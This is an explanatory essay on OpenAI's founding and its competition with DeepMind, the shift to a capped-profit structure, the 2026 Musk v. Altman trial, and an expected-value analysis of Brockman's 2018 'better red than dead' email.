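Another participant argued that openness can reduce the pressure to race. A lab that knows how far its rivals have got, and expects to catch up within weeks because they always publish, has time to stop and think about alignment. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia depended on inspections for a similar reason. The critic replied that the leading labs could share this information with each other without also giving it to potential competitors. That seems right, although it requires the leading labs to be willing to talk to each other.

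### Yudkowsky's accusation

In a 2021 Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, Yudkowsky wrote that the OpenAI launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He said that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the net effect of each of their lives was a share in the damage, "plus a rounding error". One reader assumed he was at least half joking, while others thought he meant it.

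Yudkowsky told the story more fully on Bankless. Musk had attended a conference on what to do about the looming risk of an AI disaster. Yudkowsky had hoped this was when powerful people would finally notice the problem and humanity would start acting as if it cared. Instead, OpenAI came out of the conference, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He said he cried late at night over it in 2015.

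Part of his complaint repeats Alexander's. Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and then, as Yudkowsky put it, proposed putting a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky also thought the founders were arguing about which people would get AGI when nobody knew how to control it, so it hardly mattered who won. He attributed Musk's choice to vanity, because friends had been calling Musk a Luddite and "openness" sounded like the opposite. The founders' emails offer little support for this guess. They are full of anxiety about DeepMind and hiring, and Musk kept warning about AI in public after the launch.

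The complaint that OpenAI's launch damaged cooperation would apply even if OpenAI had never published anything. Its strength depends on how much cooperation existed before the launch.

### Cooperation before OpenAI

Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but his description fits one held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, said the aim was to find research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from repeating others' remarks without permission, so that people from competing companies could talk frankly. Hassabis and Legg sat on the scientific organising committee, along with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

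A week later, an open letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its first seventy or so signatories included Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, reported that more than 5,000 people eventually signed and that Musk put up $10 million for research grants.

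Eleven months before the launch, Musk and the heads of DeepMind had signed the same text, and Musk was funding safety research that anyone could use. This was real goodwill, but the signatories had agreed only that a kind of research was worth doing. They had not promised to build AI more slowly, to let outsiders inspect their work or to join forces if two of them came close to AGI.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in January 2017 that Google's offer had not been the best financially, and that DeepMind had accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee DeepMind's work. Nick Bostrom said he could think of no other small group that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer.

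The public has learned little about what the board meant to oversee DeepMind did. DeepMind refused to say who was on it, what they discussed or whether they had officially met. Over three years the newspaper got one answer on the record, from Hassabis in January 2016, the same month he lectured OpenAI about safety. He said the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that its purpose for the moment was to educate its own members and nothing major had happened yet. Bostrom defended the silence, saying that the board dealt with long-term questions and that doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly.

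One of its meetings took place at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, they listened to the lab's plans and then used them to "double-cross him". Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers into a single team, perhaps at a secluded research centre. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that to people who shared that hope, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall", when the serpent brought evil into the garden.

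This is mainly Hassabis's side of the story. If everybody had cooperated as he wished, they would have been working on a project that he led and Google paid for. OpenAI's founders could reasonably decline to call that cooperation, since it was close to the arrangement they feared. Musk's conduct is harder to defend. If he accepted an invitation to advise on DeepMind's safety and then used what he learned to compete with it, he gave every lab a reason to keep outside critics away from its plans.

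### What survived the launch

In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he wanted the lab to enter the field "as a neutral group", collaborate widely and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But on the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill it. He told Musk that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Altman was passing on a rumour, but OpenAI responded by raising the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day and asking each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. On 22 February 2016 Musk wrote that they must hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

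Safety researchers went on meeting in spite of this. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) called a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. Fortune (2017) reported that DeepMind and OpenAI also did joint research on an algorithm that year, and that DeepMind was testing whether people could switch off an AI that became dangerous, whether an AI caused unintended side effects, and whether it coped with conditions that differed from those of its training. OpenAI's launch had not ended technical cooperation between the two labs, but it probably did end any chance of a single project, if there had ever been one.

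Companies were also fairly cautious about releasing powerful systems for years afterwards. The *Book review* suggests that the bigger blow to cooperation came in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Once the public had embraced ChatGPT, Mallaby concludes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

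The episode can support either side. OpenAI's defenders can say that a habit of caution lasted for seven years after the founding, and that a separate decision in 2022 ended it. Yudkowsky could reply that only a lab with competitors rushes out a product because of a rumour. The competitor in the rumour was itself an offshoot of OpenAI. Counting Musk's xAI, the 2015 effort to create one rival to Google had led to three. In theory, each extra team makes a race more dangerous and an agreement harder to reach.

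### What would have happened without OpenAI

Both sides largely agree about what OpenAI published and whom it hired. They disagree mostly about what would have happened without OpenAI, including whether and how soon another competitor would have appeared and whether the goodwill of 2015 would have lasted. There is some evidence on these questions, but it is all indirect.

Alexander's own account supports the view that a race had already begun. Before writing his essay, he spoke to people in the field and got the impression that teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to both keep up and remain careful. His account is second-hand, but it carries some weight because he had no wish to excuse the founders.

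The pay figures that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 also suggest that Facebook and Apple were not going to leave AI to Google. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and was paying another $800,000, while Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Facebook had also bid more than Google for DeepMind.

But a company could compete for AI researchers without trying to build AGI. Hassabis turned down Facebook's bid because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. A company that wanted AI to sort photographs and place advertisements might have taken years to decide to pursue AGI, and might have waited until someone else had shown it was within reach. So even without OpenAI, DeepMind would probably have faced a serious rival eventually, but probably not as early as 2015.

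There is better evidence that OpenAI sped up the technology. According to the *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much AI would improve through sheer scale, and fell behind for a while as a result. Hassabis and his colleagues had looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force. If DeepMind, the leading lab, did not believe in the approach that led to ChatGPT, that approach would probably have taken longer to succeed without OpenAI. It might not have taken much longer, because Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that OpenAI's text models use.

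One can defend OpenAI while accepting that it sped up AI development. In 2020 it had far less money than DeepMind. If a poor lab discovers how to build AGI, the world gets some warning before anyone can afford to do it on a large scale, whereas a lab with Google's resources may be able to do so almost at once. This defence is weaker now that OpenAI is no longer poor.

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, but his reviewer is unconvinced. The reviewer points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation, and that much of the book suggests Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unconnected with China. But non-proliferation took governments many years, and none was offering to restrain AI in 2015. Even if a race was bound to come, starting it several years early would still have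 given safety researchers that much less time.

Whether the old cooperation would have lasted is harder to judge. It depended largely on personal trust and on Google's promises to DeepMind, and Google has since abandoned its pledge to keep DeepMind's AI out of weapons. That suggests Google might have broken its other promises too, even without OpenAI. The evidence is weak, though, because Google made that decision during the race that Yudkowsky blames OpenAI for starting, and it might have found its promises easier to keep without a close competitor.

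Some defenders compare OpenAI with worse alternatives. One wrote that AGI might have come from a finance firm or an ordinary technology company, and that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was much better than he had expected a decade earlier. OpenAI did take safety researchers seriously at first. Months before the launch, Altman invited Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, three researchers concerned about safety, to a dinner about starting a lab. All three later worked at OpenAI, where Christiano spent years on alignment. But a critic pointed out in 2021 that they could probably have done similar work at DeepMind, and by then all three had left OpenAI. DeepMind's founders worried about AI too, so a defender of OpenAI has to show that it was better than DeepMind, not just better than a finance firm.

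If founding OpenAI was a disaster, some of the responsibility may also belong to people who never worked at either lab but persuaded OpenAI's founders that AGI was worth competing for. According to Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks one of the biggest effects of the movement to prevent an AI catastrophe was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Yudkowsky had done more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AGI was possible and would matter enormously.

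The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it released products that were useful but visibly fallible, so the public could discuss AI as something they had used. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), by a researcher who had once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued on this basis that OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction overall. He took this view even though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20% and had signed a public call to pause the training of the largest models. He also thought that people attacked OpenAI more than other labs because they could see more of what it did, and that these attacks would teach future companies to reveal less.

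Yudkowsky partly conceded the point on Bankless, saying that AI had become powerful enough for him to say what he had been thinking for years without baffling everyone. He did not count this as a success, because he thought people were noticing the danger only as it became a visible disaster. The launch that alerted them also led Hassabis to talk of war. Whether the greater alarm was worth the added hurry depends on whether governments and companies respond by slowing down before the hurry does its damage.

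## How competing with Google came to require capital

When Alexander and Hassabis criticised OpenAI in the winter of 2015, it was a charity with few researchers and few computers. Its founders thought being a charity was an advantage because no shareholders would press them to hurry. They later decided that nobody could keep up with Google on donations, and they fell out over who should control a lab with enough money to compete. In March 2019, OpenAI launched a company whose first investors could earn up to a hundred times their money.

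### Bidding for researchers

At first OpenAI's main expense was staff. In November 2015 Brockman was offering recruits $175,000 a year and a small share in the start-ups that Y Combinator funded. He and Altman planned to raise $100 million. Musk suggested announcing $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever others did not give. In the end Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other backers gave more than $90 million, according to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024).

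The founders did not expect to match Google's pay. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk admitted that salaries were low compared with other offers and hoped that the goal would make up for it. To some extent it did. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that the team was unmoved by the rumoured offers from DeepMind, which did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Even so, OpenAI then raised the founding researchers' salaries to $275,000.

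By February 2016 Brockman was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, whom he considered the best researcher at Google Brain, Google's other main AI group. Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Brockman's standard offer to recruits was now $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. He asked Musk how much to offer Goodfellow, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher."

This was expensive for a charity but manageable, since a small group with good ideas could do leading research on modest equipment. That same month, Sutskever told Musk that massive computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas. OpenAI could also get computing cheaply. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped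 the condition.

### Sutskever's case for bigger computers

By the following summer Sutskever had changed his mind about computers. He explained why in two emails to Musk and Brockman, both in the *OpenAI Email Archives*.

In the first, on 12 June 2017, Sutskever distinguished two uses for a large cluster, running many experiments at once and running one very big experiment quickly. Until recently, only running many at once had been practical. Google could therefore try more ideas than a university group, but not bigger ones, and he did not think this much of an advantage. Then several groups of engineers learned to make hundreds of processors work together on a single experiment. This let them run an experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time.

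Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. If so, the minimum cluster size a lab needed to compete had just become ten to a hundred times larger. OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in deep learning, within one or two months. His evidence came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Each of OpenAI's Dota experiments already used more than a thousand processor cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side. OpenAI later said it discovered through the Dota work that it would need far more computing power than it had first imagined.

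Sutskever gave the general argument on 12 July, in an email headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that neural networks were among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, and that they had been right but had needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When training takes longer, researchers struggle to remember the details and improve on the last attempt, and when it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He concluded that the speed of the available computers limits what anyone can discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

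He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had reason to believe that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. To get from $12 million to $10 billion, OpenAI would have to double its spending almost ten times.

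Sutskever was overconfident about much else in the email. He expected AI researchers to solve robotics completely within three years, and OpenAI to solve adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool an AI) by the end of August. Neither happened. He was much closer to the truth about scale, which DeepMind underestimated two years later, to its disadvantage.

In the email, Sutskever also went further than the founders' talk of a counterweight. He listed what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building safe AGI: the best AI results every year, the larger cluster, a staff of 200 by 2020 instead of 55, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of these was safety research, although he may have taken that for granted. He hoped to get the hardware advantage through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras. He thought this would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone,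 the same kind of lead the founders feared Hassabis would gain.

### The for-profit talks

Musk told Brockman on 13 July that a non-profit had definitely been the right structure early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news report about China's plans for AI and said they were perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a path in which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date.

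He and Sutskever wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion initially, since they expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million. But the talks that summer were mostly about who would own and run the company. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, while Brockman's instinct was to split them equally. At the trial in 2026, Musk testified that new investors would have diluted his majority, as they had at Tesla, where he now holds about 15%. OpenAI says it had no assurance he would ever give up his majority on the board (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). In a post quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI's founders wrote that he withheld funding during the talks. The talks ended in September with the "Honest Thoughts" email, and OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being.

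Nobody was sure how much a non-profit could raise. Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. One possible donor had disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but the donor had not firmly committed.

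In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public. Altman warned that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. Musk refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

### "Certain failure relative to Google"

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to lead Tesla's AI work, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without immediate and dramatic action. He could think of only two remedies, a major expansion of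 OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and said both might be needed.

A count of papers is poor evidence of certain failure, and Karpathy had called it an imperfect measure. Late that night he gave Musk better reasons. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been around $250 million, not counting computing, and he guessed they were now about half a billion a year. Google's parent company had made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so it could afford this even if DeepMind earned nothing. All the money OpenAI ever raised as a non-profit would have covered roughly half of DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses.

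Karpathy then raised a problem that the founders had not addressed when they defended openness. Anyone can quickly copy an idea from a published paper, he wrote, but the idea has little effect until somebody applies it at scale. A lab that cannot seriously compete but keeps publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because it does Google's research for free. In an example he did not cite, DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles, which Sutskever listed among OpenAI's recent news in July 2017.

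Karpathy thought open research would help the richest lab, whereas Alexander had feared it would help small, careless teams. Karpathy's view fits what Sutskever had said about hardware, since the lab with the most computers can do the most with a published idea. If Karpathy was right, the founders' original plan for a modest non-profit that gave its research away could have strengthened Google, the company they meant to restrain.

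A weak competitor in that position could grow or stop publishing, and Karpathy considered only how to grow. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would attract investment, but that building a product would distract it from research and that investors might push it in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car in two or three years, and car sales would pay for AI research on Google's scale. He and Musk both worked for Tesla, which would have gained OpenAI's researchers. The car took far longer than he expected, but he was right that investors would bring their own pressure.

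Musk forwarded the message a few hours later and called Karpathy "exactly right". He wrote that only Tesla could hope to "hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small. Brockman's reply to Musk that evening contains the line about everyone dying. Brockman wanted a major expansion of OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted either a merger with Tesla or full control. He got neither, and his resignation from the board took effect on 20 February 2018.

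Altman testified in 2026 that he felt Musk had abandoned OpenAI by leaving and put it in a very difficult position. He also said the departure had raised the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" style, as Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0%. He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

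### The capped-profit company

In March 2018 Altman was considering a plan under which four or five large companies would invest in OpenAI, with their returns capped at fifty times what they put in. OpenAI wanted to be a counterweight to Google but ran on Google's computers, and by December Altman was also working on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft.

He sent Musk a draft announcement of the new company, OpenAI LP, on 6 March 2019. It said that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars in the coming years and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. The founders had feared that an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up their mission, so they had invented a "capped-profit" one. The first investors could receive up to a hundred times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

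The non-profit's board would control the company. Investors and employees had to agree that the company's obligations to OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

This was a more serious attempt to restrain investors than most companies make. But with a cap so high, investors want growth nearly as much as they would without one, at least until the company is enormously profitable. The board's control also depended on its willingness to use it when OpenAI needed more money, and OpenAI needed more almost immediately. In the email accompanying the draft, Altman told Musk he was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the structure with a more conventional one, in which the non-profit initially held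 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%.

Musk's only recorded request in March 2019 was that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm. In October 2022, after hearing that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that he had seen no alternative, given how much capital OpenAI needed.

### Musk v. Altman

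The two men repeated this argument at much greater length in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, with Microsoft's help. He wanted them to pay the non-profit up to $150 billion, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

Musk testified that he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm for OpenAI as long as the tail did not "wag the dog", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said its profits would be limited and it would cease to exist once somebody had worked out AGI. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk's emails from 2018 support the lawyers'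 argument, but the need for a for-profit arm does not settle how large or powerful it should become.

Musk's lawyers called one expert on AI, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook. He testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead over everyone else. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said the resulting "winner take all" struggle was itself threatening humanity. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that someone at Google DeepMind had worried about being in a race "that they couldn't pull out of". This is second-hand, but if accurate, at least one person at the lab OpenAI's founders feared felt as trapped as they did.

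Russell's evidence did not help Musk much. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* points out that the evidence alone did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment. Musk's own company, which he founded in 2023, has also joined the race, so if the race endangers everyone, his company does too.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made the same observation on 30 April, when lawyers argued in the jury's absence about what Russell could say. She ruled that he could not discuss extinction. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that "we all could die because of AI". She answered that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite these risks, and that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She said the trial was not about whether AI had damaged humanity, although a federal court might hold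 one on that question some day. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange.

The ruling made legal sense because OpenAI's duties to a donor do not depend on whether AI could kill everyone. But it meant the jury heard a lot about the race and little about the main reason to fear it, apart from Musk's testimony that AI "could also kill everyone".

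### What the verdict left open

On 18 May, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to devtake. Altman had sent Musk the plan for the capped-profit company more than two years before the earliest date. Musk testified that he had been too busy to follow events closely and had read only the first page of some documents, according to a reporter on PBS.

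The jury answered only the questions about timing. It did not decide whether OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit, whether it broke such a promise, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the trial left open the central question of how much freedom a non-profit has to restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Nobody asked the jury whether OpenAI should have tried to match Google.

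Molo told the judge he intended to appeal, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There was no sign of a decision by 26 November, when *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, mentioned the May defeat but no appeal ruling. That article covers a separate case, in which two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple has already settled, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the case in March 2027.

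### Competitive pressure and personal ambition

Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that both sides asked the jury in closing arguments to decide whether Musk or Altman was telling the truth. The emails from 2017 and 2018 are a better guide to why OpenAI changed, because most of the people who wrote them were trying to run a lab rather than win a lawsuit.

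The financial pressure was almost certainly real. Sutskever, Karpathy and Musk disagreed about what OpenAI should become, but they all thought it needed far more computing power than its existing funds could buy. Musk, who had the least reason to exaggerate this need in OpenAI's favour, gave the highest estimate of the cost.

The pressure to compete with Google does not explain the fight over control. Google's 100,000 GPUs were a reason to find investors, but not for Musk to own more than half the company or run it. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman becoming chief executive, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge". The others had personal motives too. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," according to 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to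 oust Musk*. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replied that Musk had picked out snippets of the journal that tell a very different story in context. Brockman has since made a fortune from OpenAI, but that is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2017.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios after the trial that nobody could really believe love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he said. That explanation is too simple for 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they would give up their shares and personal control to keep working with him, then risked losing him over who would control AGI. Desire for power and concern for humanity are also hard to separate here, because fear of Google made personal ambition easier to justify. Musk could believe OpenAI would fail unless he ran it, while the others could believe they were protecting the world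 by stopping him.

Another reason OpenAI needed billions was that it had chosen to match Google's AI, a choice the founders hardly discussed. It could have studied safety or advised governments for much less. Altman rejected that course in one sentence of the draft charter he sent Musk in April 2018, which said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within an hour.

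## The 2018 argument that winning does not matter "if everyone dies"

Brockman wrote his email to Musk at 10:56 p.m. on 31 January 2018, about nine hours after Musk had warned OpenAI's leaders that they would certainly fail against Google. Most of the email is a plan for growth. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course and thought "the best future will come from a major expansion of OpenAI". The sentence about everyone dying comes in the second half, in a list of things OpenAI had to do to keep people's good opinion.

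### The plan around the sentence

Brockman began by writing that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that such people were willing to donate and much more willing to invest. He wrote that OpenAI had to spend the next three years building its own AI hardware and a "massive AI data center", and assembling the best software team in the field to work on algorithms, public demonstrations and safety. He wanted the staff to grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 100 by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020.

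He also wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within those three years. He did not explain why he believed this or say how many of the 900 people would work on safety.

Then, under the heading "Moral high ground", Brockman called that high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and listed four ways to keep it. OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, because its duty was to humanity. It should put more effort into safety, give governments advice they could trust, and get researchers to see it as a lab that did public good and kept the others honest.

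In the full text that OpenAI published in 2024, the sentence about everyone dying appears in the item on safety. Brockman wanted real work on the control problem instead of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI therefore needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, since it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

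### "Better red than dead"

During the Cold War, people who said "better red than dead" meant that they would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. Political Dictionary's *Better Red Than Dead* dates the first known use to July 1958, in an American newspaper's advice column. Opponents of communism reversed the phrase to "better dead than red". Some people believe they took it from a German slogan by Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, but according to Word Histories' *‘better red than dead’* (2018), the Oxford English Dictionary found no evidence that the German version is older.

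For OpenAI, "red" would mean that a rival had won. So Brockman was telling Musk that a victory for Google, which they had founded OpenAI to prevent, would still be far better than extinction.

The slogan is a poor guide to action because it leaves out probabilities. Governments in 1958 had to decide how much risk of nuclear war to run to make communist rule less likely, not choose between certain communism and certain death. A person could prefer red to dead and still think a small risk of war worth running. The slogan also rests on the assumption that whoever gives in will survive. A country that surrendered could expect the other side not to launch its missiles, but if a lab lets a rival win, the rival's AI may still kill everyone.

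### A limit on racing or a message

Brockman may have meant the sentence as a limit on what OpenAI would do to win. He may also have meant it to persuade recruits, donors and officials to support OpenAI.

His wording emphasises how OpenAI presents itself. He called the moral high ground a tool, and he wrote about what OpenAI should "communicate" and how people should perceive it. He later wrote that OpenAI lost recruits, "but pretty much only on comp" (pay). A lab that cannot match Google's salaries has to offer something else, and a clear conscience costs it little. For the board he suggested the head of the Partnership on AI, an industry group that he said Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce the passage, in which he wrote that she would bring a lot of outside credibility.

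Musk had used the same phrase four months earlier. On a call in September 2017 about how to turn the non-profit into some kind of company, he said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", according to notes that OpenAI released in 2026.

Brockman's private journal also casts doubt on the first item in his list, staying a non-profit. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". Less than three months later he told Musk that OpenAI's moral high ground depended on trying to remain a non-profit. The judge cited the entry when she sent Musk's case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With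 Musk*. Luciano-Adams's *OpenAI Co-Founder Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot* reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about it in court.

OpenAI says the journal entry shows that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's demand for a firm commitment to the non-profit because they did not want to make a promise they might break. That explanation is reasonable, and "try our best" is not a promise. But in the same entry Brockman ranks a well-funded non-profit second, after a b-corp with the right controls, so he was presenting his second choice as a point of principle.

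Brockman was probably sincere about extinction. He was writing privately, to colleagues and to Musk. He did want to please Musk, and *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he told Musk in an email that month that it was an honour to work alongside him. But OpenAI's leaders also talked about extinction in other discussions. In the September call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to minimise existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction, by building friendly AGI. Two months after Brockman's email, Altman sent Musk a draft charter containing the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first.

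A sincere message could even have slowed the race, because DeepMind would have had less reason to hurry if it had believed that OpenAI would rather lose than risk everyone's lives. But a plan to grow more than twentyfold in four years would have made that hard to believe.

Brockman most likely meant the sentence but had not worked out what it required. He gave numbers only for things that would have made OpenAI bigger. He did not name a level of danger at which OpenAI would slow down, or say how it would recognise that a race was still close near the end.

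In 2023 Brockman proposed a new version of OpenAI's charter, writing that its leaders had come to see capitalism as "a positive force" rather than a constraint. The board never approved it, Luciano-Adams reports. In May 2026 Brockman testified that the non-profit mission had given OpenAI "moral high ground" over competitors like DeepMind, according to askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. A week later, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from Altman's testimony that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground.

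### Survival times worth

The argument in Brockman's sentence may be good or bad whatever he meant by it. He gave no numbers, but it has a simple mathematical form. Count extinction as worth nothing, and give a score to the future that people would have if they survived and a particular developer had won. Then:

expected value = chance of survival × worth of the winner's future

If the chance of survival is zero, the result is zero whoever wins.

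Suppose OpenAI's leaders value a future under OpenAI at 1 and a future under Google at 0.8. If OpenAI stays out of the race, Google builds AGI without hurrying and humanity has a 0.90 chance of surviving, so staying out is worth 0.90 × 0.8, or 0.72. Suppose also that OpenAI would be certain to win if it raced, which is the most favourable case for racing. Racing is then worth the chance of survival times 1, so it is the better choice only if that chance stays above 0.72.

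This limit is much looser than "better red than dead" suggests. OpenAI's leaders could let the risk of extinction rise from 10% to almost 28% for a future they think is somewhat better than Google's, and still judge racing the better choice. If they rated Google's future at 0.3, staying out would be worth only 0.27, and they could justify racing as long as the risk of extinction stayed below 73%.

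So a lab can accept Brockman's sentence and still gamble with everyone's lives. Ruling that out requires a different principle. One such principle is that a company has no right to impose a large risk of death on people who never agreed to it, however good a future it expects to bring. "Not willing to destroy the world" sounds more like that principle than a calculation of expected value.

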